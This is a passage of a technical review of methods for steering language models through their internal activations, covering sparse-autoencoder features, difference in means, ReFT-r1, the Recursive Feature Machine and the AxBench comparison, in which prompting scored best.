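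Wu and colleagues designed a version of ReFT, called ReFT-r1, to make one vector do both jobs. During training, the vector w first gives every token i a detection score,

aᵢ = ReLU(w · xᵢ)

The method then averages the k highest scores in the text and uses this average, m, as the steering strength at every token:

xᵢ' = xᵢ + m w

If four tokens score 0, 3, 5 and 1 and k is 2, then m is 4 and the method adds 4w to all four. The loss combines the improbability of the desired response with a penalty on the remaining scores:

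loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | …) + λ Σ (aᵢ outside the top k)

In the example, the penalty is λ(0 + 1). The vector can steer strongly only if it also detects something in a few tokens, and the penalty discourages it from responding to all of them. After training, researchers add w at a strength they choose, as they would any other steering vector. ReFT-r1 was competitive at both detection and steering in AxBench.

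Hsu and colleagues separate the two jobs instead. To steer a model towards answering programming problems in C++, they train a probe on 200 prompts, half asking for C++ and half for Python, and take a direction d from it. Ten problems paired with C++ solutions then train only the strength:

x' = x + (c · x + c₀)d

The vector c and the number c₀ are learned, so the strength of the push depends on the activation, as it does with clamping. The direction still serves as a detector for the concept, and most of the examples need only a label. But on several tasks this method could steer the model somewhat even when d was random, though generally less well than with a direction from a probe. So when training can choose the strength for each token, a good result is weaker evidence that the direction itself represents the concept.

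### The Recursive Feature Machine

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin published a more elaborate method in *Science* in February 2026, after a first version in *Aggregate and conquer* the year before. The method is based on the Recursive Feature Machine, a general algorithm for finding which directions in data matter for a prediction. The algorithm fits a curved function and then extracts directions from it, whereas a linear probe can represent only a score that rises steadily in one direction.

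The training data are prompts with labels. To separate Isaac Newton from the American football player Cam Newton, Beaglehole and colleagues took sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles and put each one after the question "Is the following fact about Isaac Newton?" They labelled sentences about Isaac 1 and sentences about Cam 0. For languages, they used half-finished translations, either into the new language or back into the original one. Labels can also be graded, as in the product reviews they used for sentiment, which had customers' ratings from 1 to 5. Difference in means would require dividing these ratings into two groups first.

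Each prompt gives one activation per layer, taken at its last token. The method then treats every layer separately. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the activations of the n prompts at one layer. The prediction for a new activation z is a weighted sum of its similarities to them:

f(z) = β₁K(z, x₁) + … + βₙK(z, xₙ)

K(z, x) = exp(−(1/s) √((z − x)ᵀM(z − x)))

The similarity K is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by s. The matrix M determines how much each direction counts towards the distance. At the start, M is the identity matrix, which gives ordinary distance. The weights come from a standard technique called kernel ridge regression, which amounts to solving one equation:

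β = (K + μI)⁻¹y

Here K is the table of similarities between all pairs of training prompts, y is the list of labels, and μ is a constant that limits overfitting. With a few hundred prompts, the calculation is small.

The next step is to find the directions the prediction depends on. At each training activation, the method computes the gradient gᵢ of f, the direction in which the prediction rises fastest. It then replaces M with the average of the products gᵢgᵢᵀ, called the average gradient outer product, and fits f again with the new distances. Beaglehole and colleagues ran eight rounds of this at each layer.

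Suppose two training activations have gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1). Averaging each gradient's outer product with itself gives a matrix with 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the next round, a one-unit difference in the first coordinate counts as a distance of 2, while one in the second still counts as 1. Predictions can then depend more on the first coordinate, which affected them more in the previous round.

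The concept direction is the top eigenvector of the final M, the unit vector v for which the average of (v · gᵢ)² is largest. In the example it is (1, 0). Because of the square, gradients that point in opposite directions don't cancel, so the method can find a direction along which the score rises in one place and falls in another. The square also gives v and −v the same average, so Beaglehole and colleagues choose whichever makes the projected activations correlate positively with the labels.

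To steer, they add each layer's direction at that layer and at every token, with the same strength for all layers. In some experiments, they left out the last five layers. To steer with two concepts, they add a weighted sum of the two directions at each layer. They tried strengths of 0.2 to 0.8 on Llama 3.1 8B and 4 to 9 on Google's Gemma 2 9B, so the same strength can have very different effects in two models.

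The 2025 version used as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), the method in the *Science* paper, which covers 512 concepts, needed fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one Nvidia A100 processor to find the patterns for a concept and steer with them. Hsu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the *Science* paper, describe the additional search for a suitable steering strength as slow, because the model has to generate a batch of responses at each strength and a person or another model has to rate them.

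The method's added complexity helps more with some concepts than others. In the 2025 version, the method was better than linear and logistic regression at making models rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, and it beat difference in means by a wider margin. For translation between human languages, all of these methods did about equally well.

### The choice of token

The position from which researchers take activations can matter more than the algorithm. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) reused the same 512 concepts, algorithm and data, and changed only this position. Each prompt gave one of 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and asked for the model's thoughts on it. Half of the prompts began with an instruction such as "Personify someone who is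 afraid of marriage."

Every prompt in the chat format of Llama 3.1 8B ends with the same four tokens, including one that opens the header of the assistant's turn and one that closes it. When the activations came from the opening token, steering succeeded for about 75 per cent of the fears in the benchmark, compared with about 10 per cent for the closing token. For moods, steering succeeded 73 per cent of the time with the opening token and 99 per cent with the closing token.

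Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore choose the token separately at each layer, taking the one with the highest attention weights on the instruction. The model uses these weights to move information between tokens. Across all 512 concepts, this raised the success rate to 78 per cent, from 49 per cent with the closing marker used in the earlier work. So a failed attempt at steering is weak evidence that a model has no direction for a concept, since the researcher may have looked for it at the wrong token.

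The labels can also mislead, because they record whether a prompt contained the instruction, not whether the instruction had any effect. An instruction to play someone who is afraid of snakes should strongly affect an answer about one's greatest fear and hardly affect an answer about the colour of the sky, but both prompts have the label 1. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced this label with the amount of attention from the chosen token to the instruction. With these graded labels, the Recursive Feature Machine steered more than 90 per cent of the concepts.

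### Starting from a description or a word

Another way to deal with instructions that have no effect is to look at what the model writes. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) does this and automates the whole procedure for character traits such as sycophancy. The researcher supplies only the trait's name and a short description. A language model uses these to write pairs of instructions, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, along with questions likely to bring out the trait and a guide for scoring the answers. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.

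A judge model then scores the answers, and the researchers keep only those that show or lack the trait as intended. They average the activations over the tokens of each answer, take the difference in means at every layer, and test which layer works best for steering. The method uses the oldest calculation in this section but produces and checks the examples in a new way. A person still has to choose the trait and describe it, and the vector depends on how the two language models interpret the description.

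With the Jacobian lens, a 2026 technique from Anthropic, researchers can start from a single word and need no example texts of the concept. A Jacobian, J, is a table of the rates at which the numbers in one layer's activation affect those in a later layer's. According to *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, the lens applies the Jacobian to an activation, then applies the model's final normalisation and its unembedding, the step that turns the last activation into a score for every possible next token. This translates an activation in the middle of the model into words.

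A steering direction follows from running this translation backwards. Let u be the unembedding vector for a word, so that the word's score is the product of u with the final activation. Leave out the normalisation for simplicity. Adding αd at the earlier layer changes the final activation by about αJd, and the word's score by about

α u · (Jd) = α (Jᵀu) · d

For a push of a given size, the score rises most when d points along Jᵀu. This gives a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. Like the attribution formula for features, it is a linear estimate that can fail for large pushes. As with the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse", the direction may also only make one word more likely. Many concepts, such as the fear of marriage, have no single token.

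Researchers can also analyse the Jacobian without choosing a word. *An exploration of the J-lens* uses a standard matrix decomposition to find the direction with the largest effect on the output scores, then the most effective direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Ayyub and Strand, in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, do the same between two layers, which takes about 15 passes through the model for each pair. These directions take little compute to find and need no labels, but someone still has to find out what each one does.

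### Labels or a large dictionary

For a single concept that somebody can name, the labelled methods take far less compute than the one-off training of an autoencoder. The advantage is even greater for rare concepts, because only an autoencoder with a very large dictionary would include them. Difference in means needs only a few dozen texts about such a concept, and a language model can write them.

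Autoencoders become more attractive as the number of concepts grows, since one training run gives every feature at once and other researchers can reuse the result. But Wu and colleagues scaled up labelled methods too, training collections of ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means directions as large as an autoencoder's dictionary. Their benchmark took its list of concepts from the feature labels of an existing set of autoencoders, which shows that labelled methods still need another way to find concepts that nobody thought to list, like the one in the Othello network.

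Researchers can also use labelled texts to choose among an autoencoder's features. In one comparison, Wu and colleagues used the same 144 texts for the autoencoders as for the other methods. For each concept, they chose the feature whose activation best separated texts with the concept from texts without it, instead of relying on the feature's label.

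## Does amplifying a feature do what its label predicts?

A feature's label is usually based on the texts that activate it, but steering also relies on the assumption that raising the feature's activation will make the model write about the same thing. An autoencoder's training doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be tested separately. The best-known tests date from May 2024.

### The demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet

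Templeton and colleagues clamped individual features in Claude 3 Sonnet and read what the model wrote. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its highest observed activation, the model claimed to be the bridge. Another feature, labeled "transit infrastructure", was active on trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. When they clamped it to 5 times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge in an answer that had none without the clamping. They also steered the model with features for deception and other safety-relevant concepts.

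Computer code allows a stricter test because there is a correct output to compare with. The researchers gave the model a short, correct Python program with a function that adds two numbers, called with 1 and 2. With the "errors in code" feature at 3 times its maximum, the model continued the program with an error message about Python being unable to add two integers. They then used a version with a variable misspelt as "rihgt". The model normally continues this version with an error message about the undefined name, but with the feature at −5 times its maximum, it gave the answer 3. When the prompt also ended with the symbol that Python displays before a new line of code, the model rewrote the function with the spelling corrected. The researchers warn that this last result is sensitive to the details of the prompt.

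The most specific result came from a feature for addition. It is active on the names of functions that add numbers, whatever those names are, and on a function that calls another function that adds, but not on one that calls a function that multiplies. The researchers asked the model for the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2. Unsteered, the model answered 2. With the addition feature at 5 times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its inputs. A feature that only made the word "addition" more likely would probably not have changed the result.

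Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a 24-hour demonstration from the same week, in which the public could talk to a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up. Asked how to spend $10, the model recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic called the intervention a "precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, in contrast to a prompt or fine-tuning. The edit was precise in that it changed one feature, but it affected most of the model's answers, which mentioned the bridge whether or not it was relevant.

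### Steering where a feature is normally inactive

The team wrote the labels by looking at texts that activate the features, then steered on texts that don't, so the experiments test the labels. If a user asks about landmarks in San Francisco, the model will probably mention the Golden Gate Bridge anyway, so a steered answer about the bridge proves little. A question about how to spend $10 gives the model no reason to mention the bridge. Steering with the feature could have had no effect there, or it could have produced something that tends to accompany the bridge in text, such as the style of a travel guide. Instead, the model mentioned the bridge itself, which supports the label with evidence that wasn't used to write it.

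Setting the bridge feature to 10 times its maximum on a text unrelated to bridges puts the model in a state it never reaches by itself. The result shows what the feature's direction can do when strongly amplified, but not what the feature ordinarily contributes. Measuring that requires removing the feature from texts where it is active and seeing what changes. Templeton and colleagues did this in some cases, such as the question about Kobe Bryant and Sacramento, but not for most of the features they steered with.

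The researchers also hand-picked the examples, and said that the bridge and transit features weren't representative of the whole set. They chose a suitable strength for each feature and judged the results by reading them. They didn't report how many of the features they amplified failed to produce the expected effect, so the examples show that some labels predict the effects of steering, but not how many do.

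The standard for success was also fairly loose. From a label about references to the Golden Gate Bridge, we would expect a steered model to talk about the bridge more, but not to claim to be the bridge. That claim still counted in the label's favour because the topic was right.

Another objection is that researchers label a feature mainly from the texts that activate it most strongly, although it is weakly active far more often. The label may therefore describe an unusual state of the feature. The transit feature, for instance, is also weakly active on mechanical instructions about which holes to put a part through. Templeton and colleagues reply that the strongest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. They add that setting very weak activations to zero can make features more specific without much loss in reconstruction.

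This answers only part of the objection. Weak activations are common, and later layers might combine them with other features in ways that the top examples don't show. Steering at 10 times the maximum can't resolve this, because it tests the label at strong activations, where the label was already most reliable.

### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) reports a systematic test on the same model, with a fixed set of features, a fixed range of strengths and measures chosen in advance. The researchers selected 29 features related to social bias and political ideology and ran every evaluation on every feature. Two of the evaluations measured bias. BBQ uses multiple-choice questions that cover nine kinds of social bias, and the other uses questions about abortion and immigration written by a language model. Two more measured capability, using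 general knowledge questions (MMLU) and biomedical questions (PubMedQA).

The researchers varied the steering factor from −20 to 20. The model's accuracy on the capability questions stayed close to normal between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. They were surprised to find that the usable range was the same for all 29 features. They looked for effects on bias only within this range, so damage to the model's general abilities is unlikely to explain the results.

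Some of the results matched the labels. As the steering factor rose from −5 to 5, a feature labelled "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. A feature for left-wing ideologies reduced that share by 47 points, and one for political neutrality raised it from 32 to 50 per cent, an even split.

Other results did not match what the labels suggested. Amplifying a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the gender bias score by 10 per cent over the same range, although someone hoping to make the model fairer might well have chosen to amplify it. The researchers suggest that the steered model may have overemphasised gender in its answers. They also point out that a label describes the topic of the texts that activate a feature, which alone doesn't determine whether amplifying the feature will increase or reduce bias.

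The same feature raised the age bias score by 13 per cent, more than it raised gender bias, even though it isn't necessarily active on texts about age. Results on the immigration questions were similar. The pro-life feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points and the political neutrality feature increased them by 24, while the immigration feature changed them by only 3.9.

Anthropic suggests that the concepts behind these features may be correlated. If so, the pro-life feature might contribute to something broader, such as a conservative outlook, and its label would be too narrow. The left-wing feature fits this explanation, since it reduced both anti-abortion and anti-immigration answers. But the study didn't test the explanation, which doesn't obviously account for the gender and age results.

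Turning up either of two features, "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance", tended to lower the scores for all nine kinds of bias in BBQ. At a factor of 5, the multiple perspectives feature lowered the overall bias score by about 3 per cent, the age score by 17 per cent and the disability score by 7 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality feature may have reduced accuracy slightly. Both labels correctly predicted the direction of the effect, but the researchers needed the evaluation to find out which of the many plausible features would work.

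The measurements are noisy because the researchers estimated each probability from ten sampled answers. They also steered the model while it read the question as well as while it answered, so some off-target effects might come from a distorted reading of the question. The study tested only 29 features from a dictionary of millions. But it gives much better evidence about side effects than the 2024 demonstrations did, because it measured what each feature did on topics it wasn't supposed to affect. The researchers concluded that there is no inherent reason for the contexts that activate a feature to match the behaviour it produces.

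### What activates a feature and what it promotes

The inputs that activate a feature may not predict its effect on the output, so each needs its own description. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and finance, especially competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war, which the label "business competition" would not predict. Together, the two descriptions suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in contexts such as trade wars and bidding wars.

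An output-side description can be very cheap. One method takes the feature's direction d and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to it:

w = W_U · LayerNorm(d)

This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a language model briefly summarises the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The calculation treats the direction as if it reached the end of the model unchanged, so it is less reliable for early layers. A second method amplifies the feature on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most, which takes the intermediate layers into account.

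Gur-Arieh and colleagues then tested how well each kind of description predicts the effects of steering. They amplified a feature and collected the texts the model wrote, and did the same for two other features chosen at random. A judge model received the first feature's description and all three sets of texts, and had to pick the set that matched. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For features in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49 per cent of the time with the usual input-side descriptions, and 55 to 57 per cent of the time with descriptions from the two output-side methods. Combining the approaches did better still. The input-side descriptions thus carry some information about what steering will do, but the judge using them was wrong about half the time, even though the other texts came from unrelated features.

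The researchers also compared the two descriptions of 100 features by hand. In 41 cases the descriptions were similar. In 23 they covered different but compatible aspects, as in the war example, and in another 23 the output description was a more general version of the input description. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear relation. This sample probably makes labels look better than they are, because it included only features whose descriptions had passed both an input test and an output test.

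Output-side descriptions also helped find inputs for features that had seemed dead. In Gemma 2 2B, the team built prompts from the tokens that each such feature promotes or suppresses, and activated 62 per cent of the apparently dead features in the residual stream. For most of these, a prompt with a single ordinary token was enough. So a feature can look dead because the sample of texts was too narrow, although activating it with an artificial prompt doesn't show that it matters in normal text.

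### The output score

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) proposes two scores for judging, before generating any long texts, whether steering with a feature will clearly affect the output. Both start from the 20 tokens that the feature's direction favours most, found with the projection described above. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. A high score means that the feature activates on the same tokens that its direction favours.

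The output score requires an intervention. The model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", while the researchers strongly amplify the feature. They find the listed token that the model now ranks highest among its predictions and compute

P = (1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary. The score is P with steering minus P without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. Without steering, the best listed token has rank 500 and probability 0.0001, so P is about 0.0001. With steering, a listed token has rank 1 and probability 0.8, so P is about 0.8, and so is the output score. Without steering P is usually close to zero, so one run of the model per feature is enough.

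Two features of Gemma 2 2B show the difference. One is active on words like "primary", and its direction favours the same words. Its input score is 0.82 and its output score is nearly 0. Moderate amplification had no recognisable effect, and strong amplification made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". So the feature affected the model by changing what it treated as its input. The other feature has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its direction favours "hair". At a suitable strength, the model continued the words "She saw" with a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, it only repeated "hair".

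Arad and colleagues calculated both scores for 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Few features scored high on both, and those that did were less useful for steering. For example, amplifying a feature for "contact" filled the text with the word "lenses".

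The researchers then steered with the features and counted how often words from the list appeared in each 20-token continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 across all features and 1.1 to 1.4 among those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random selections of the same size brought no significant improvement. Part of the gain from selecting by output score comes from favoring late layers, since late-layer features alone averaged about 0.8.

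This test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of words. A feature that makes its listed words more likely after one prompt will probably do so after others. The researchers also used the concepts and graders from AxBench, where a judge model rates whether a text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. They report scores two to three times as high as those Wu and colleagues had found for autoencoders. Filtering accounts for only part of that gain, because their own replication without any filter already scored higher than the published results. Compared with that replication, filtering raised the average from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another.

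Neither score uses the feature's written label. The output score replaces the label with a small steering experiment, so it doesn't support using labels as predictions. Jørgensen and Hansen go further and treat features as probes with unknown labels, which must then come from labelled data.

Choosing features by their activation statistics has a similar weakness. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features whose activations best track a behaviour are not, as a group, the best to steer with. Features whose directions resemble a probe's often steer about as well, possibly because the autoencoder has split one concept among several features.

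The attribution formula given earlier shows why amplifying a feature may not do what its label predicts. The effect of a small push depends on g · d, which can be zero for the output the researcher cares about even if the feature's activations track a behaviour perfectly. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes this distinction formally. A score for how well a feature's activations separate two kinds of text doesn't determine how much editing the feature will change the output.

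### The same feature in different contexts

The effect of an edit also depends on the input text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the scores of all possible next tokens. Removing a feature always changes the activation along the same direction, but the changes in token scores seldom aligned across contexts, and few features had one consistent effect.

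The researchers relate this to a difference between features for information and features for operations. A feature for the country a city belongs to has fairly stable content, but a feature that helps the model copy an earlier word from the prompt has no content of its own, since the word is different each time. On a task where the model had to find a label in the prompt and repeat it, removing nine such copying features together cut accuracy from 100 to 18 per cent, while removing nine similarly active features left it at about 94 per cent. But the copying features' effects on the output were mostly scattered, so "copies an earlier word" could be a correct label and still not let us predict which words steering would produce. Features for facts had more orderly effects, which usually spread over several directions. These experiments removed features and did not amplify them, so they are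 indirect evidence about amplification.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered four models by adding feature directions, using 300 features in each. A feature steers cleanly if its effect on the output is consistent across contexts and it disturbs few other features for a given size of effect. Duan measured both properties and tried to predict them from statistics available before steering, such as how close a feature's direction is to its neighbours' and how strongly that direction points towards particular output words. For one version of the consistency measure, predictions correlated with results at about 0.4 to 0.6.

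These predictions were useful in different ways for different models. In GPT-2 small, features predicted to be clean were both more consistent and less disruptive than those predicted to be messy. In Llama 3.1 8B, the features predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer other features per unit of effect but were no more consistent. The most informative statistic also differed between models, so screening features this way requires first measuring some steering effects in each new model.

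### Steering grids

Most tests of a label amplify one feature at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that this can miss important effects. Their grid varies the strength, including negative values, and the steering direction, which can be one feature, several features at once or random. They applied it to small versions of Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 and to Llama 3.1 8B, mostly with questions like "What's a question that fascinates you?" and ordinary tasks such as writing a recipe for tomato soup.

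One feature in Qwen was labeled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active on phrases where the model denies having thoughts or emotions. The researchers asked the model questions about its nature, such as whether it is sentient, and counted disclaimers in 96 answers at each steering strength. For scale, the activations at this layer have an average length of about 1,577.

| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
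|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

The label correctly predicts the fall in disclaimers on the left. On the right it predicts at least as many disclaimers as before, but they became rarer and then disappeared. At +500, the model often wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but most of those answers soon began repeating phrases. Only 12 of the 96 met the researchers' standard for intact text, compared with 89 without steering. At this strength, it is hard to tell whether the change reflects an unexpected meaning of the feature or damage to the model.

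Gemma provided a cleaner case. Pushing a feature with a similar label in the negative direction reduced disclaimers from 97 to 61 per cent of answers, as the label predicted. But every answer also used a collective "we", which the label did not predict and which had appeared in only 6 per cent of answers before. The text remained as fluent and varied as usual.

The researchers also suppressed the Qwen features for the philosophy of mind, the disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos all at once. Suppressing any one of the three at the same strength left unrelated tasks intact, but with all three suppressed, the model's outputs included a soup recipe with a normal layout and meaningless codes in place of the ingredients. The labels give no reason to expect that recipes depend on these features.

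Three pushes together are larger than one, so the experiment needed controls. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount produced such codes in 6 of 2,400 texts, compared with 7 of 72 for the three features. Five other groups of three features produced none in 360 texts, although they damaged the output in different ways. In Llama, however, one feature with an equally large negative push did about as much harm as three, and random directions did almost none. The claim that feature directions do more damage than random ones of the same size is therefore well supported, but the special role of the combination is less certain.

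A common automatic check for damaged text flags very short texts and words repeated many times in a row. In this study, it flagged none of the answers at +500 in the table, although their vocabulary was less than half as varied as normal. Other experiments that rely on such a check may count broken text as successful steering.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do not estimate how often labels fail in these ways. They screened 50 Qwen features with a rule they fixed in advance and found no further convincing case. But the rule missed the disclaimer feature, and steering strengths large enough to change Qwen's style usually damaged its text too.

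### Success rates for randomly chosen features

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, come closer to measuring a general success rate because they chose features at random. They used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and sampled 300 live features from an ordinary TopK autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature. The researchers steered with every feature on three prompts, at the same strength each time, and a judge model rated the results from 1 to 5. A 3 meant the steered text was no closer to the described concept than the unsteered text, and a 4 or 5 counted as success. Of the 900 attempts, 57 succeeded, or 6.3 per cent.

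This rate is much lower than the Golden Gate Bridge example would lead readers to expect, though the two results are not directly comparable. Pythia-70M is far smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, and a single strength for all features will be wrong for many of them. Still, the low rate suggests that the famous examples depended heavily on the choice of feature and strength.

The aim of the study was to improve on this rate by changing how the autoencoder learns. The researchers added a penalty on the size of its weights to the usual loss:

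λ_w (‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

The two terms are the sums of the squared encoder and decoder weights. The decoder's directions had a fixed length of 1, so in practice the penalty acted on the encoder. It eliminated about 90 per cent of the features, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 live. Those that survived were more reproducible. Across three training runs from different random starting points, about 35 per cent of live features recurred under a strict criterion, compared with less than 2 per cent without the penalty.

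Steering succeeded in 72 of 555 attempts, or 13 per cent, about twice the earlier rate. But the researchers left out 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid description. If those features count as failures, at three attempts each, the rate falls to 72 out of 900, or 8 per cent, and most of the improvement disappears.

The study also measured whether more accurate labels better predict the effects of steering. Each label had a score for how well another model could use it to predict the feature's activations on new texts. In the ordinary autoencoder, this score's correlation with steering success was 0.06, which is statistically hard to distinguish from zero. With the penalty, the correlation was 0.14, which is detectable but weak. Even a label that accurately predicts when a feature is active is therefore a poor guide to whether steering with that feature will work. Jedryszek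 and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from having fewer features, and that an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 features might do as well, but they did not train one.

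## Does feature steering work better than prompting or fine-tuning?

Even when steering with a feature has the effect its label predicts, a one-sentence prompt or a few labelled examples might work better. Templeton and colleagues made a first, informal comparison in an appendix to the Claude 3 Sonnet paper. They took seven cases where feature steering had worked and where they had found the feature quickly, from one or two example texts. They used the same examples to build a "few-shot" direction, the difference in mean activations at the last token. They then added this direction to the model's activations and adjusted its strength by hand, raising it when nothing changed and lowering it when the output became nonsense.

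The few-shot direction worked about as well as the feature for gender bias and agreement, but only the feature steered the model usefully for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine. The team could not interpret any of the few-shot directions from the texts that scored highest along them.

The comparison favoured features because the team included only concepts for which feature steering had already succeeded. A difference in means also does badly with so few texts because it includes incidental differences between them, such as length and wording. Features avoid this problem because their directions were already learned when the autoencoder was trained, so the examples are needed only to choose one. Choosing one of 33,554,432 features takes 25 yes-or-no answers, while building a direction from scratch requires estimating every coordinate.

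The result therefore supports using features when examples are very scarce. Templeton and colleagues expected that other methods might do as well or better with more examples, and more examples are cheap. At the price Wu and colleagues report for machine-written examples, 144 texts for each of 16,000 concepts would cost less than $140.

### How AxBench scores an answer

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to compare steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on a larger scale. They tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, the model answered ten instructions drawn at random from a standard collection, so most were unrelated to the concept. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one for each concept using five of the instructions, and scored the method on the other five.

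A judge model gave every answer three marks of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, responding to the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Marks of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any mark is 0, the score is 0.

Jørgensen and Hansen later used the same scoring on steered answers from Gemma. When they amplified a feature for alcohol, Gemma correctly gave "bonsoir" as the French for "good evening" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. When they amplified a feature for China, Gemma answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That answer received 2 for the concept but 0 for the instruction, so its overall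 score was 0. The Beijing answer is good evidence that the feature represents China, but it fails the benchmark, which measures whether steering produces usable answers.

### Prompting came first and features near the bottom

For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote an instruction to include the concept, and the researchers placed this instruction before the task. For fine-tuning, they trained the model on the 72 texts that contained the concept.

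One of the fine-tuning methods was LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix unchanged and learns a correction that it adds to it, the product of two thin matrices. *On representation steering* (2025), a post on the website of AxBench's first author, compares the size of this correction with those of a steering vector and a full matrix. In a model with activations of 4,096 numbers, a rank-8 LoRA correction stores two matrices of 4,096 × 8 numbers, or 65,536 in all. That is 16 times as many as a steering vector, but a full 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would have almost 17 million.

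The table gives the average scores, with the two layers of each model combined.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (learned changes to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder features | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |
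| Linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of the smaller model, for only 20 concepts because of the cost, and this scored 0.676.

The average scores indicate roughly how often each method succeeded at all. An answer scores 0 if any of its marks is zero, and between 1 and 2 otherwise. Feature steering averaged 0.165, so between 8 and 17 per cent of its answers avoided a zero. For prompting, the range is 45 to 89 per cent.

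Difference in means had an average score almost 50 per cent higher than the features did, but it beat them on only 59 per cent of concepts, counting each tie as half a win. Prompting beat the features on about 95 per cent.

Prompting's lead also grew with model size. Its score rose by half from the 2B to the 9B Gemma model, while the scores of the methods that add a vector barely changed or fell. Alex Turner's group at Google DeepMind found that their optimised steering vectors no longer beat prompting on the second version of Gemini 1.5, a much larger model, when tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two sizes of Gemma and one result on Gemini are not enough to establish a trend, but they give no sign that steering catches up as models improve.

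With every method, stronger steering steadily lowered the scores for following the instruction. At the earlier layers, the concept scores rose at first, then fell once the steering became too strong. ReFT-r1 offered the best trade-off throughout, with the highest concept score for any given instruction score.

### Better detection did not bring better steering

AxBench also tests whether each method can detect a concept in a text. It measures this by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Suppose two texts with the concept score 5 and 2, and two without it score 3 and 1. The text with the concept scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

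Features chosen by their labels scored 0.695 at detecting concepts. When Wu and colleagues instead used the labelled texts to choose the feature for each concept, the score rose to 0.917, close to the 0.942 of difference in means. Many of the features chosen by label were evidently not the best detectors of their concepts. But the new choices did not improve the steering score, which went from 0.165 to 0.157.

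The linear probe has an even larger gap between detection and steering, with an AUROC of 0.940 and a steering score of 0.098. Both results fit the earlier finding that a direction can track a concept well but have little effect on the output.

High detection scores are also less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, almost the same as the well-chosen features. Vocabulary alone was enough for most of the task, even though the test included difficult texts that used a related word in another sense.

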